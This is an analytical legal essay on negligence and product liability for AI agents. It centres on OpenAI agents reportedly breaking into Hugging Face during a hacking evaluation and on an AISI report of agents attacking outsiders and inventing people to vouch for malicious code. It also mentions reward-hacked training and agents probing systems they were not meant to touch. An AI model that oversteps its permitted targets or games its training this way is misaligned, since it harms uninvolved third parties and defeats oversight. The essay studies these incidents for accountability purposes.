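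Supervision was also weak by the standard of ordinary penetration testing, in which a firm like Coalfire knows where its testers are working. The attorneys general of fifteen states wrote in a letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI identified its own agents as the culprits only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff made the connection the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, so on either account Hugging Face noticed first.

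The letter demands that OpenAI stop all internal evaluations of this kind until it shows that it can run them "in a controlled and responsible way". Even these critics, then, don't object to the purpose. They accept something like the training claim but reject the testing claim. On their view, a company that can't yet contain the test shouldn't run it, however useful the result.

OpenAI doesn't publicly claim that the testing purpose excuses it either. It gives the evaluation's purpose as a reason for the reduced safeguards, but it also writes that the incident "should never have occurred", which is an apology of sorts, though not an admission of legal liability.

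### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

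California relies on two legal theories. The first is its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI's testing was unfair and unlawful, and that its public assurances about safety were deceptive. The second is public nuisance, which broadly means unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to, such as health or safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions, which would make the practices a nuisance even to people the July attack did not affect.

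California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages.

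The complaint challenges the testing purpose directly, alleging that OpenAI puts safeguards into its released models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it experiments and trains. OpenAI's account matches much of that description. The parties disagree over whether it was reasonable to test this way, and the distinction between refusals and monitors seems the most promising way to decide that. A court that treated every missing safeguard alike would make it hard for anyone to measure what a model can do.

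The state wants several remedies:

- a court order making OpenAI change its practices
- the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them
- any profits OpenAI made from the risky practices
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, from each defendant found responsible

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, a single defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement about safety, the total could be enormous. The order to change its practices would probably matter more than a $200,000 penalty.

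The press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the attorney general's office, says that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is perhaps the simplest objection to the testing claim. OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to gain from what it learned, while Hugging Face suffered the intrusion without having any say in the test. A good purpose might justify taking a risk without justifying making someone else pay for the harm, and for some especially dangerous activities the law makes even a careful operator pay.

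OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. According to Smalley, the company also points to the technical report it published, the independent investigation it commissioned, the organisations it notified and the safeguards it has since strengthened.

The complaint about unfair selection has some merit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had also reported their own incidents by early August, and suing only the company with the worst publicity may lead others to publish less. Salib notes that companies currently have little legal duty to disclose such events. Frazier adds that existing state reporting laws probably wouldn't cover them, because those laws usually apply only when an incident causes a certain amount of financial loss or threatens life. Much of what the public knows about the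 July attack came from OpenAI's own reports.

But the reply is a weak answer to the charge of carelessness. If ten carmakers all let their test cars escape, each of the ten banks still has a claim. The reply may even hurt OpenAI, because a careful lab would have planned for a challenge that every major lab has identified. Improvements made after July also don't show that the company took reasonable care before then.

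Hugging Face has taken a different approach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. California's suit is a state enforcement action, so even if California won completely, the case wouldn't settle what a maker owes a third party in negligence.

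### No sale and no ordinary user

The incident resembles the escaped car in nearly every important way. The maker was still testing, no customer was involved, the system left the place where it was supposed to stay, and the victim hadn't agreed to any of it. The main difference is that the maker in the story deliberately trained its system to rob, while OpenAI describes a less direct cause. During a training run that contributed to the research model, some agents cheated by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and the training ended up rewarding this. The company thinks that may have encouraged similar behaviour in the July tests.

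The robber car is further away.

| | Hugging Face incident | Escaped car | Robber car |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker was doing | Measuring skill at break-ins | Testing the car | Selling the car for errands |
| Who gave the instruction | OpenAI | The maker | A customer |
| What the instruction was | Attack a practice target | Rob a simulated bank | "Take me to the bank" |
| Did the maker set out to teach the illegal skill? | OpenAI describes accidental rewards for cheating | Yes | Yes |
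| Could the maker stop the system directly? | Yes, once it noticed | Yes, if it noticed | Only if it kept a connection to the car |

The research model was told to attack something and attacked the wrong thing. Nobody had bought it or asked it to do a chore. The robber car commits a crime when asked to make a lawful withdrawal, which is a bigger departure from what was asked. OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that such a departure is less likely with the usual protections in place. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The company's own figure comes from hacking tasks rather than errands, but it gives some reason to think that a sold system behaves better than a stripped-down one.

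The same figure counts against the robber car's maker, which on the plainest reading added no protections. If safeguards can make so large a difference, leaving them out of a product is very hard to excuse. A tester has a reason to leave off the refusals, because they would spoil the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply when a driver is using the car to get cash.

For that reason the sale claim fails even if the other two succeed. Selling the car to families doesn't help test banks. The maker may have commercial reasons for doing it, such as avoiding the cost of building two models or hoping that errands will pay for the testing business, but those reasons aren't part of the testing purpose. The bank could accept everything the maker says about the value of security tests and still ask why the maker also sold the car for errands.

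The maker could also have kept the two markets apart. OpenAI gives approved defenders access to its models for security work through a programme that Hugging Face joined after the attack. A carmaker could similarly sell the robbing skill only to testers who show a bank's written permission, and lock it in every other car. The carmaker would still be responsible if a tester entered the wrong address, but it would not have to answer for an ordinary customer's car robbing a bank to get someone cash.

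## Foreseeability

With the testing excuse gone, the bank still has to prove that the carmaker was negligent, and most of that dispute would be about what the company should have seen coming. Judges use foreseeability for three different jobs in a negligence case:

- Duty: could a reasonable maker foresee that its conduct might harm someone in the bank's position?
- Breach: was the harm likely and serious enough that a careful maker would have done more to prevent it?
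- Remoteness: is the loss the kind of harm that made the conduct careless, or is it too far removed from the carelessness?

The bank has to succeed on all three.

### Duty: the woman on the platform

*Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928) is the standard case on duty. In 1924, two guards on a Brooklyn railway platform helped a man with a newspaper-wrapped package onto a moving train. The package, which contained fireworks, fell and exploded. The shock knocked over some scales, which hit Helen Palsgraf as she waited for another train. A jury awarded her $6,000, but New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three.

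Cardozo, the chief judge, accepted that the guards might have been careless with the package. But he held that they had done no wrong to a woman standing some way off, because nothing about the package suggested danger to her. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that courts should limit liability by asking how closely the carelessness and the injury were connected. Many American states have since followed Andrews. In new kinds of case, English courts consider foreseeability but also ask whether the parties' relationship was close enough and whether a duty would be fair.

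The robber car's maker owes the bank a duty on either view, because the bank, its tellers and its customers are the most foreseeable victims of a car whose training gave it a habit of robbing banks.

The surprise car's maker also owes the bank a duty, at least to keep the car from driving through the front window. It might argue that this duty doesn't extend to the cash. Cardozo left open the related question of whether carelessness that threatens only minor property damage can make someone liable for an unforeseeable bodily injury. But the window and the cash are both property, so a judge may find the distinction too fine. The maker has better arguments on breach and remoteness.

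### Breach: the Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put breach into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let *B* be the cost (or burden) of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Foreseeability enters through *P*, which is the probability a reasonable maker would have estimated before the sale. Hindsight doesn't count.

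Take a fleet of robber cars that makes 20 million trips to the bank a year. It commits one robbery per 100,000 trips, and each robbery costs the victim $50,000. That comes to 200 robberies and an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose that keeping the skill out of the consumer car would cost $2 million a year. The maker is then saving itself $2 million by exposing banks to five times as much, which is negligent under the formula. The answer depends on the rate:

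| One robbery per | Robberies a year | Expected loss | Negligent to leave the skill in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trips | 2,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 100,000 trips | 200 | $10 million | Yes |
| 500,000 trips | 40 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 million trips | 20 | $1 million | No |
| 10 million trips | 2 | $100,000 | No |

The break-even rate depends on the other figures. If one robbery in a hundred killed somebody, and a court valued the life at $10 million, the average robbery would cost $150,000. The break-even rate would then be about one robbery per 1.5 million trips.

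A "No" in the table also means only that the maker isn't negligent for omitting this one precaution. Suppose a prompt asking the driver to approve anything unusual would cost $200,000 a year and stop half the robberies. At one robbery per million trips, it would save banks $500,000, so the maker would be negligent to leave it out.

The formula has an odd consequence for software. Keeping the skill out costs about the same however many cars the company sells, while the losses grow with the fleet. A small company whose cars make only 2 million trips a year would cause $1 million in losses at the original rate, and could say that a $2 million fix wasn't worth it. Its cars are exactly as dangerous per trip as the big company's. (The bank could reply that a company too small to make its car safe can stop selling it for errands, which may cost less than $1 million.)

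Jurors usually hear about "reasonable care" rather than the cost-benefit formula. They may also disapprove of a company that calculated how many bank robberies by its cars would cost less to allow than to prevent.

The surprise car's maker has no harmful training to leave out, so the likeliest precaution is a test. Suppose the maker had seen a 1% chance that the car would rob one bank per 100,000 trips. In that 1% of cases, a conclusive test would let the maker spend $2 million on a fix and avoid $10 million in losses, a net saving of $8 million. The test is therefore worth 1% of $8 million, or $80,000. Skipping it would be careless if it cost $50,000 but not if it cost $500,000.

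### Remoteness: the kind of harm

In 1921 an English court held that careless defendants must pay for every direct consequence of their carelessness, however strange. Dockworkers had dropped a plank into a ship's hold, striking a spark that started a fire. Later judges limited liability to harm of a foreseeable kind.

The defendant need not have foreseen how the harm would come about. Cardozo accepted this too, citing an earlier ruling that required only that a careful person would clearly have seen that an accident could happen.

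Suppose that in the gym the cars learned to ram the doors, but the sold car sends the teller a forged message from head office. The bank would call this theft from a bank by a car that had learned to steal from banks. That seems right, even though the maker would like to call it fraud by forged message, which it never expected. Reinforcement learning finds methods that nobody wrote down, so if an unexpected method were an excuse, the makers of such systems would almost always have one.

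Some losses would still be too remote. If news of the robbery started a rumour, depositors panicked and the bank failed, the maker should probably pay for the stolen cash but not for the collapse.

The surprise car's maker benefits more from this rule. If it skimped on testing how the car behaves near pedestrians, and better tests would by chance have exposed the robbing too, then its carelessness contributed to the robbery. But the purpose of those tests was to prevent road injuries, so a court could well decide that the bank's loss is the wrong kind of harm.

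### When a crime breaks the chain

An intervening cause is an event that comes between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Some intervening causes relieve the defendant of liability, and defendants often argue that another person's crime is one of them. Hyundai and Kia have made that argument in several American courts.

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and Kia made 25 models without an engine immobilizer, which stops a car from starting without the right key. According to *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, teenagers began posting videos in late 2020 that showed how to start the cars with a USB connector, often in under a minute, and thefts rose sharply.

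The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated 16 December 2025, alleges that the thefts were "entirely foreseeable", the same phrase the attorney general later used about OpenAI's agents. According to the complaint, the same models came with immobilizers as standard in Canada and Europe. In Berkeley, Hyundais and Kias went from 1% or 2% of car thefts in 2019 to 38% in 2023. But California sued under its unfair competition and false advertising laws, not for negligence, so the complaint doesn't directly raise the question of whether a thief's act breaks the chain of causation.

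Other claimants did raise foreseeability. Kia and Hyundai moved to dismiss claims by several hundred insurers, arguing that the acts of car thieves are "unforeseeable superseding causes". A federal judge in California let the insurers proceed, finding it sufficiently arguable that the missing anti-theft devices made thefts foreseeable, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023).

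A later case was harder for the claimants because they were suing over crashes. A 15-year-old in a stolen Kia killed Matthew Moshi while fleeing the police, and a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai badly injured Donald Strench. Ohio's courts had long held that an owner who leaves the key in the car isn't liable for a thief's driving. In *Qualitee Moshi v. Kia Motors Am., Inc*, Bloomekatz (2025), writing for two of three federal appeals judges, held that this rule doesn't protect manufacturers. Another person's act, even a criminal one, doesn't break the chain of causation if it is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. Manufacturers must also recognise risks that an ordinary owner would miss, though these companies did not have to foresee a social-media craze. Federal regulators had reported in 1968 that 18.2% of stolen cars became involved in accidents.

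Judge Murphy dissented because he thought the missing immobilizer was "merely a condition" that a thief exploited, like a key in the ignition. Ohio's highest court had refused to make owners insurers of the public even when a claimant presented accident statistics, so in Murphy's view its reason was policy, not a lack of foreseeability. He has a point about the precedents, though a company with millions of cars is in a very different position from an owner with one. The ruling only allowed the claims to continue.

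Foreseeability alone may also not be enough to create a duty. The same appeals court that described the thefts let negligence claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025) reports. But it asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed a duty to cities there. In 2001 the New York court had held that gun makers owed no duty to the relatives of people killed with handguns, because there were so many possible claimants and each gun had passed through so many hands. It wanted better evidence that the makers were "a direct link in the causal chain" and could realistically have prevented the killings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024) argued for the carmakers that foreseeability alone creates no duty to guard against other people's crimes. The case settled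 in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), apparently before the New York court had answered.

None of this helps the robber car's maker much. Its own product commits the robbery, with no criminal intervening, so the link is very direct. If the driver secretly hopes for a robbery, a guilty person does intervene, but the chance that somebody may request a robbery is one reason not to sell a car that robs on request. By contrast, the getaway car's maker can foresee that a few robbers will buy its cars, but it still avoids liability because selling an ordinary car isn't careless.

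The immobilizers also allow a rough Hand calculation. Bloomekatz puts the cost at about $170 a car, which comes to about $2.4 billion across the 14.3 million cars that Claims Journal mentions. The insurers wanted "more than $1 billion", so the case for immobilizers may depend on also counting deaths, injuries, uninsured losses and police time.

### What counts as notice

Notice is information that would lead a reasonable maker to expect the harm. The best source is usually the maker's own tests. BankRobberGym's records show that the car can rob banks, but they are weaker evidence of what it does on errands. The maker would have to simulate errands to learn that, including some where the cash machine is broken or the driver's card fails. If the simulation is realistic, three robberies in 300,000 trips would indicate the rate in the Hand example, one per 100,000.

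Even a large test can miss a rare harm. If the system commits an average of one robbery per 100,000 trips, a test of 100,000 trips will still show no robberies about 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point of one in 500,000, the maker would need about 1.5 million simulated trips without a robbery.

Published research can also put a maker on notice. According to Bloomekatz, claimants can use industry knowledge, research literature and statistics to show what a manufacturer should have known, because a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product and test for possible hazards. This makes it harder for the surprise car's maker to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since published experiments have found models breaking explicit rules when lawful methods failed. But the results vary so much between models that they give a maker a reason to test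 its own car but little basis for predicting the result.

A maker can also learn what harm to expect from incidents at other organisations. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 19 unsanctioned actions by the institute's agents, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

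AISI recorded attacks on outsiders in ten of 122 test runs, about 8%, but that figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. AISI had turned off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, the assignment was to hack something, and in some runs faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Still, any maker that has read the report knows that a current model may attack outsiders, without being told to, in order to finish a task.

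AISI says the behaviour went beyond what it had anticipated. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters, though he was writing with hindsight. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, and a cautious tester might have paused to check its own set-up. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the agents' instructions and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules, not broken them. If so, a careful reader could perhaps have spotted the gaps beforehand.

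Foreseeability also depends on when the maker learned of the harm. Bloomekatz gave the viral videos no weight in judging the design of the cars, because the videos appeared years after the companies had built the cars. Likewise, a robbery in June doesn't show that a maker was careless to sell the car in January. But if the maker can update its cars remotely, leaving them unchanged in July is a new decision, made with knowledge of the June robbery. California's complaint also criticises what Hyundai and Kia did after the thefts began. It alleges that thieves could get round the companies' software update, and that the companies at first refused to fit a protective metal sleeve for every owner who wanted one.

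### The objection that nobody can predict these systems

A carmaker might object that this reasoning assumes a predictable product, and that a car that makes its own plans isn't predictable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that this argument will succeed. They imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The system's autonomy shields the user, the deployer and the developer because it obscures the foreseeability and intent that the usual legal rules depend on. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further, arguing that it may be impossible to separate the human contribution from the machine's, because such systems behave partly at random, change as people use them and adapt to new settings. For injuries, it proposes replacing the inquiry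 into causes with strict or no-fault schemes.

Negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, so harm done by a system can meet this test even though nobody can predict each step that leads to it. Similarly, insurers can sell fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down this year.

The objection is especially weak for the robber car, because its maker trained it in a way that made this harm likely. The maker rewarded the car thousands of times for getting cash out of banks, then sold it to people who would ask for cash at banks. Similarly, an owner who has trained a dog to bite should expect it to bite, even if nobody could have predicted whom or when.

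The maker's one decent answer is that it expected robberies in the gym but had no evidence that the habit would carry over to errands, and no published experiment has tested quite that. But the bank doesn't have to show that a robbery was probable on any given trip. In the Hand example, the maker was careless if it should have expected more than one robbery per 500,000 trips. A maker that had never checked would struggle to explain why it assumed its car was safer than that.

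The objection would be stronger if the robber car blackmailed its driver, because the gym would be poor evidence that anyone should have expected blackmail. The surprise car's maker can make the same argument about the robbery itself, but it shouldn't press the point too hard, because a company that tells the court nobody can know what its car will do next admits that it knowingly sold an unpredictable car.

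Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* also proposes a way to trace fault back to people, using features of the system as evidence. It treats how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. This might help a bank suing over the surprise car. The bank needs less help against the robber car's maker, because the scoring program shows what the company was rewarding.

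### Whether liability discourages testing

If a bad test result counts as notice, a maker might prefer not to test. Whether that pays depends on the rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new car robs banks often enough to cause $10 million in losses. A test costs $100,000 and reliably finds the problem, and fixing it costs $2 million. The maker's expected costs are:

| The maker is liable for | If it doesn't test | If it tests |
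|---|---|---|
| Only the dangers it knew about | $0 | $300,000 |
| Dangers a reasonable test would have found, too | $1 million | $300,000 |

Under the rule in the top row, a company that cares only about money never tests. Ordinary negligence law and the duty of expertise that Bloomekatz describes are closer to the bottom row, where the untested car costs its maker $700,000 more.

That advantage depends on victims recovering their losses. If they recovered less than 30%, the maker that didn't test would pay under $300,000 and come out ahead. Banks notice missing cash and have cameras, but the owner of a hacked computer may never find out whose agent did it. The incentive to test is therefore probably weaker for the software that the car represents than the table suggests.

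A maker gets most of the benefit of testing by testing privately and fixing what it finds. If it also publishes the results, it supplies evidence to people who may sue it. A company therefore has less reason to disclose an incident than AISI, which sells nothing and says it disclosed its own so that others could learn from it.

American federal courts don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, since otherwise owners might be afraid to fix a broken stair. That protection generally doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair. Extending it to published safety tests would encourage openness, but it would deprive some victims of their best evidence. It seems better to let courts see the results and be strict about what they prove. A test with the filters off measures what a system can do. If judges treated every alarming score as proof that the maker expected harm in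 ordinary use, makers would run easier tests and learn less. This strictness would do little to help the robber car's maker, because the bank could use the gym itself as evidence without citing any test scores.

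## When a system that works as trained is defective

Besides arguing that the maker was careless, the bank could seek compensation under product liability, which makes companies pay for harm that defective products cause. It would then have to show that the robber car was defective. That looks hard, because nothing in the car broke, and it did what its maker had trained it to do by rewarding it for getting cash out of banks.

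### Three kinds of defect

American courts mostly sort defects into three kinds. The scheme comes from section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which judges often follow but don't have to.

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, which "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", in the wording that Open Casebook reproduces.
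- A design defect is present in every unit. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe", in the words that FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* quotes.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

If a download error scrambled the software in one car, and only that car robbed a bank, the bank would have a manufacturing claim and the maker's care would be no defence. The robber cars, however, all run the same software. It seems better to say that the design of a trained system is the finished software, which the maker copies into each car. The bank's lawyer might argue instead that the maker intended a car that robs only banks that have agreed, so every car that robs a stranger departs from the intended design. But nearly every accident departs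 from what the designer hoped for, so under this argument almost nothing would count as a design defect.

That the car works as trained is a good answer to a claim of defective manufacturing, but not to a claim of defective design, because training was part of how this maker designed the car. A lawnmower without a blade guard can likewise be defective even though it works exactly as its designer intended.

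### What consumers expect

Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The robber car is defective under this test because a passenger who asks for a ride to the bank doesn't expect the car to rob it. The bank isn't a consumer of the car, but American courts generally let bystanders sue over defective products.

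The surprise car fails the test just as clearly. The test depends only on how the product behaves, and to a passenger the two cars behave identically, so it makes no difference that one of them was trained in BankRobberGym.

One weakness of the test is that people's expectations follow their experience. The first car to rob a bank would shock everyone, but after five years of news reports about such robberies, buyers might expect one occasionally, and the same car would seem less defective. Ordinary people may also have no settled view of how safe a complicated product should be, so judges tend to reserve the test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. A bank robbery surely qualifies, but an AI agent opening a file it should not have opened may not.

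### Whether the risks outweigh the benefits

The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Most states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a teaching text, calls this requirement controversial, partly because it makes claimants prove something that could have been just useful evidence. California lets claimants use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant using the risk-utility test shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

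The comparison resembles the cost-of-care calculation in negligence and often gives the same answer, though it judges the product rather than the company's conduct. The robber car is best compared with the same car without the robbing skill. Both cars drive people to work, so that benefit cancels out. As far as the story shows, people who buy the car for errands gain nothing from the robbing skill. Even a small risk from the skill therefore outweighs its benefit to them, unless removing it is expensive or damages something useful.

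The surprise car does better on the risk-utility test because the bank has to describe what its maker should have built, and "a car that doesn't rob banks" is closer to a goal than a design. For the robber car, the bank can point to the car as it was before it entered the gym, which the maker already had and could have sold. So the training does matter under this test, mainly because it makes the safer alternative easy to identify.

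### Four safer designs

The bank would probably propose one of four alternatives.

| Design | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for testers, so that the consumer car never enters the gym | Maintaining two models | A capable car may work out how to rob a bank anyway |
| One model, with the skill removed from the consumer version | Extra training and testing, and perhaps some loss of related skills | The removal may only hide the skill |
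| A check before any action that could harm an outsider | Delays and false alarms | A driver who wants a robbery will approve it |
| Restricted access, with the skill locked unless a tester shows a bank's permission | Checking customers and permissions | The lock has to hold against thieves and against the car |

The maker can build a separate model without paying for most of the training twice, because it can train one car to drive, copy it, and send only one copy to the gym. A separate model is probably the bank's best proposal, since it removes the cause of the robberies. The proposal is less convincing for software agents if the maker can show that any agent good enough to repair flaws also knows how to exploit them.

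Removing the skill after training seems to take less work, but it is harder to verify. Some remedies for emergent misalignment, for example, only hid the problem from standard tests. A maker that relied on removal would need to test the system in conditions likely to bring the skill out before claiming that it was gone.

The usefulness of a check before acting depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. The earlier fleet makes 20 million trips to the bank a year and commits 200 robberies. If the check catches 95% of robberies but interrupts 1% of innocent trips, it prevents 190 robberies a year and interrupts about 200,000 innocent trips, or more than 1,000 for each robbery it stops. Many drivers would learn to press "approve" without reading. If it interrupted only one innocent trip in 10,000, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a year, or roughly ten per robbery prevented,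 which most people would probably tolerate.

A prompt saying "Rob this bank?" goes to the wrong person, because the driver can't consent on the bank's behalf. A better check would block the robbery unless the bank itself had confirmed that it was a test. That is close to restricted access, which OpenAI already uses in its programme for approved defenders. But this maker has trained its car to get through locks, so the check should probably run on the maker's servers, out of the car's reach.

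The bank needs to show only that one of these designs, even an imperfect one, was reasonable and would have reduced the risk enough to matter.

### Whether a warning could be enough

A warning prevents harm when the reader can do something about the danger. Someone who reads a label about the top step of a ladder can stay off that step and still use the ladder. Suppose the maker of a car trained to rob banks leaves the car unchanged and prints "may rob banks" on the dashboard. The driver can heed that warning only by not taking the car to the bank, which is one of the things people buy a car to do.

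The bank can't heed the warning label because it never sees the dashboard. The maker could write to every bank in the country, but it would then be asking strangers to pay for guards against its own product. The label would also be a written admission that the maker expected robberies.

Under the comments published with the American rule, a maker that can reasonably provide a safer design should generally do so rather than rely on a warning. The EU's new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), is stricter. Under it, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

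A warning might well be enough for the tester's car. Its buyers are professionals who want a car that robs banks, and they can use it safely by following an instruction to get the bank's written permission first.

### Whether American courts treat AI software as a product

Unlike a car, an AI agent that runs on its maker's servers may not count as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically seen software as a service. Strict product liability doesn't normally apply to services, though a claimant can still sue the provider for negligence.

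*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision the other way. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. She alleged that the program passed itself off as a real person and even a lover. In May 2025 Judge Conway of a federal trial court in Florida let the product claims go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also let Garcia sue Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could apply to a company whose model runs inside someone else's agent.

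Conway's distinction fits the bank robbery, because a robbery isn't an idea or an expression. Chatbots are a hard case because they do harm through words, which may be protected speech. A software agent that breaks into a computer types commands, but the damage comes from what the commands do.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two practising lawyers, describe a wider switch from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, trace a similar change to lawsuits against social media companies over features such as endless scrolling. According to them, courts now ask whether a particular feature works like something they already judge under product law, such as a default setting or a safeguard, rather than whether software in general is a product. This approach favours the bank in the dispute over whether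 to judge the whole car or only its robbing skill.

Ulmer and colleagues add that even a company that wins its case may first have to hand over records of its internal tests and design decisions. For this maker, those would include records of the training gym.

*Garcia* is fairly weak authority, though. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), so later claimants may have little to collect.

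Many lawsuits have been filed in 2026, but they have so far settled few questions. In February a California court grouped a dozen suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an administrative label that decides no legal question. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint from a man who attempted suicide, alleges both strict liability and negligence for the design of GPT-4o and for the lack of warnings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants in October.

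The rulings have been narrower. On 13 April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that a parallel case in a state court should end the federal one, so the judge didn't need to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denies that it is, and made that argument to a Florida federal court in three suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Until appeals courts settle the matter, the maker of a software agent can reasonably contest whether the agent is a product, a point the carmaker has to concede about its car.

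### When the only loss is money

Even if the bank proves a defect, it may not get its money back. American product liability covers harm to people and property, according to FindLaw. Courts generally reject claims for purely financial loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. Most negligence claims face a similar limit, so the bank can't avoid the problem by arguing negligence instead.

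In 2001 New York's highest court applied this limit and rejected claims by Manhattan businesses that had lost customers and money after part of an office tower's wall collapsed and the city closed nearby streets. If police closed the street after a robbery by the robber car, the sandwich shop next door would also be unable to recover its lost sales.

Judges usually give two reasons for the limit. Buyers can protect themselves against a disappointing product in their contract with the seller, and a single accident can cost a huge number of people money. Neither reason applies well to the bank, which had no contract with the maker and is the one obvious victim of the robbery. A court might therefore be more generous to the bank than to the sandwich shop, though this isn't certain.

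A lot may depend on how the car gets the money. Banknotes are the bank's physical property, so losing them is probably harm to property, though the maker could reply that product liability covers property a product damages, not property it takes. If the car instead sends a forged message and a teller wires out $100,000, the loss looks purely financial because nothing physical is gone. The distinction seems arbitrary here, since the bank loses $100,000 either way. It is a bigger problem for people whose computers an AI agent breaks into, because their main losses are often staff time, copied data and interrupted business.

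### The European directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces European rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A maker can be liable however careful it was, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

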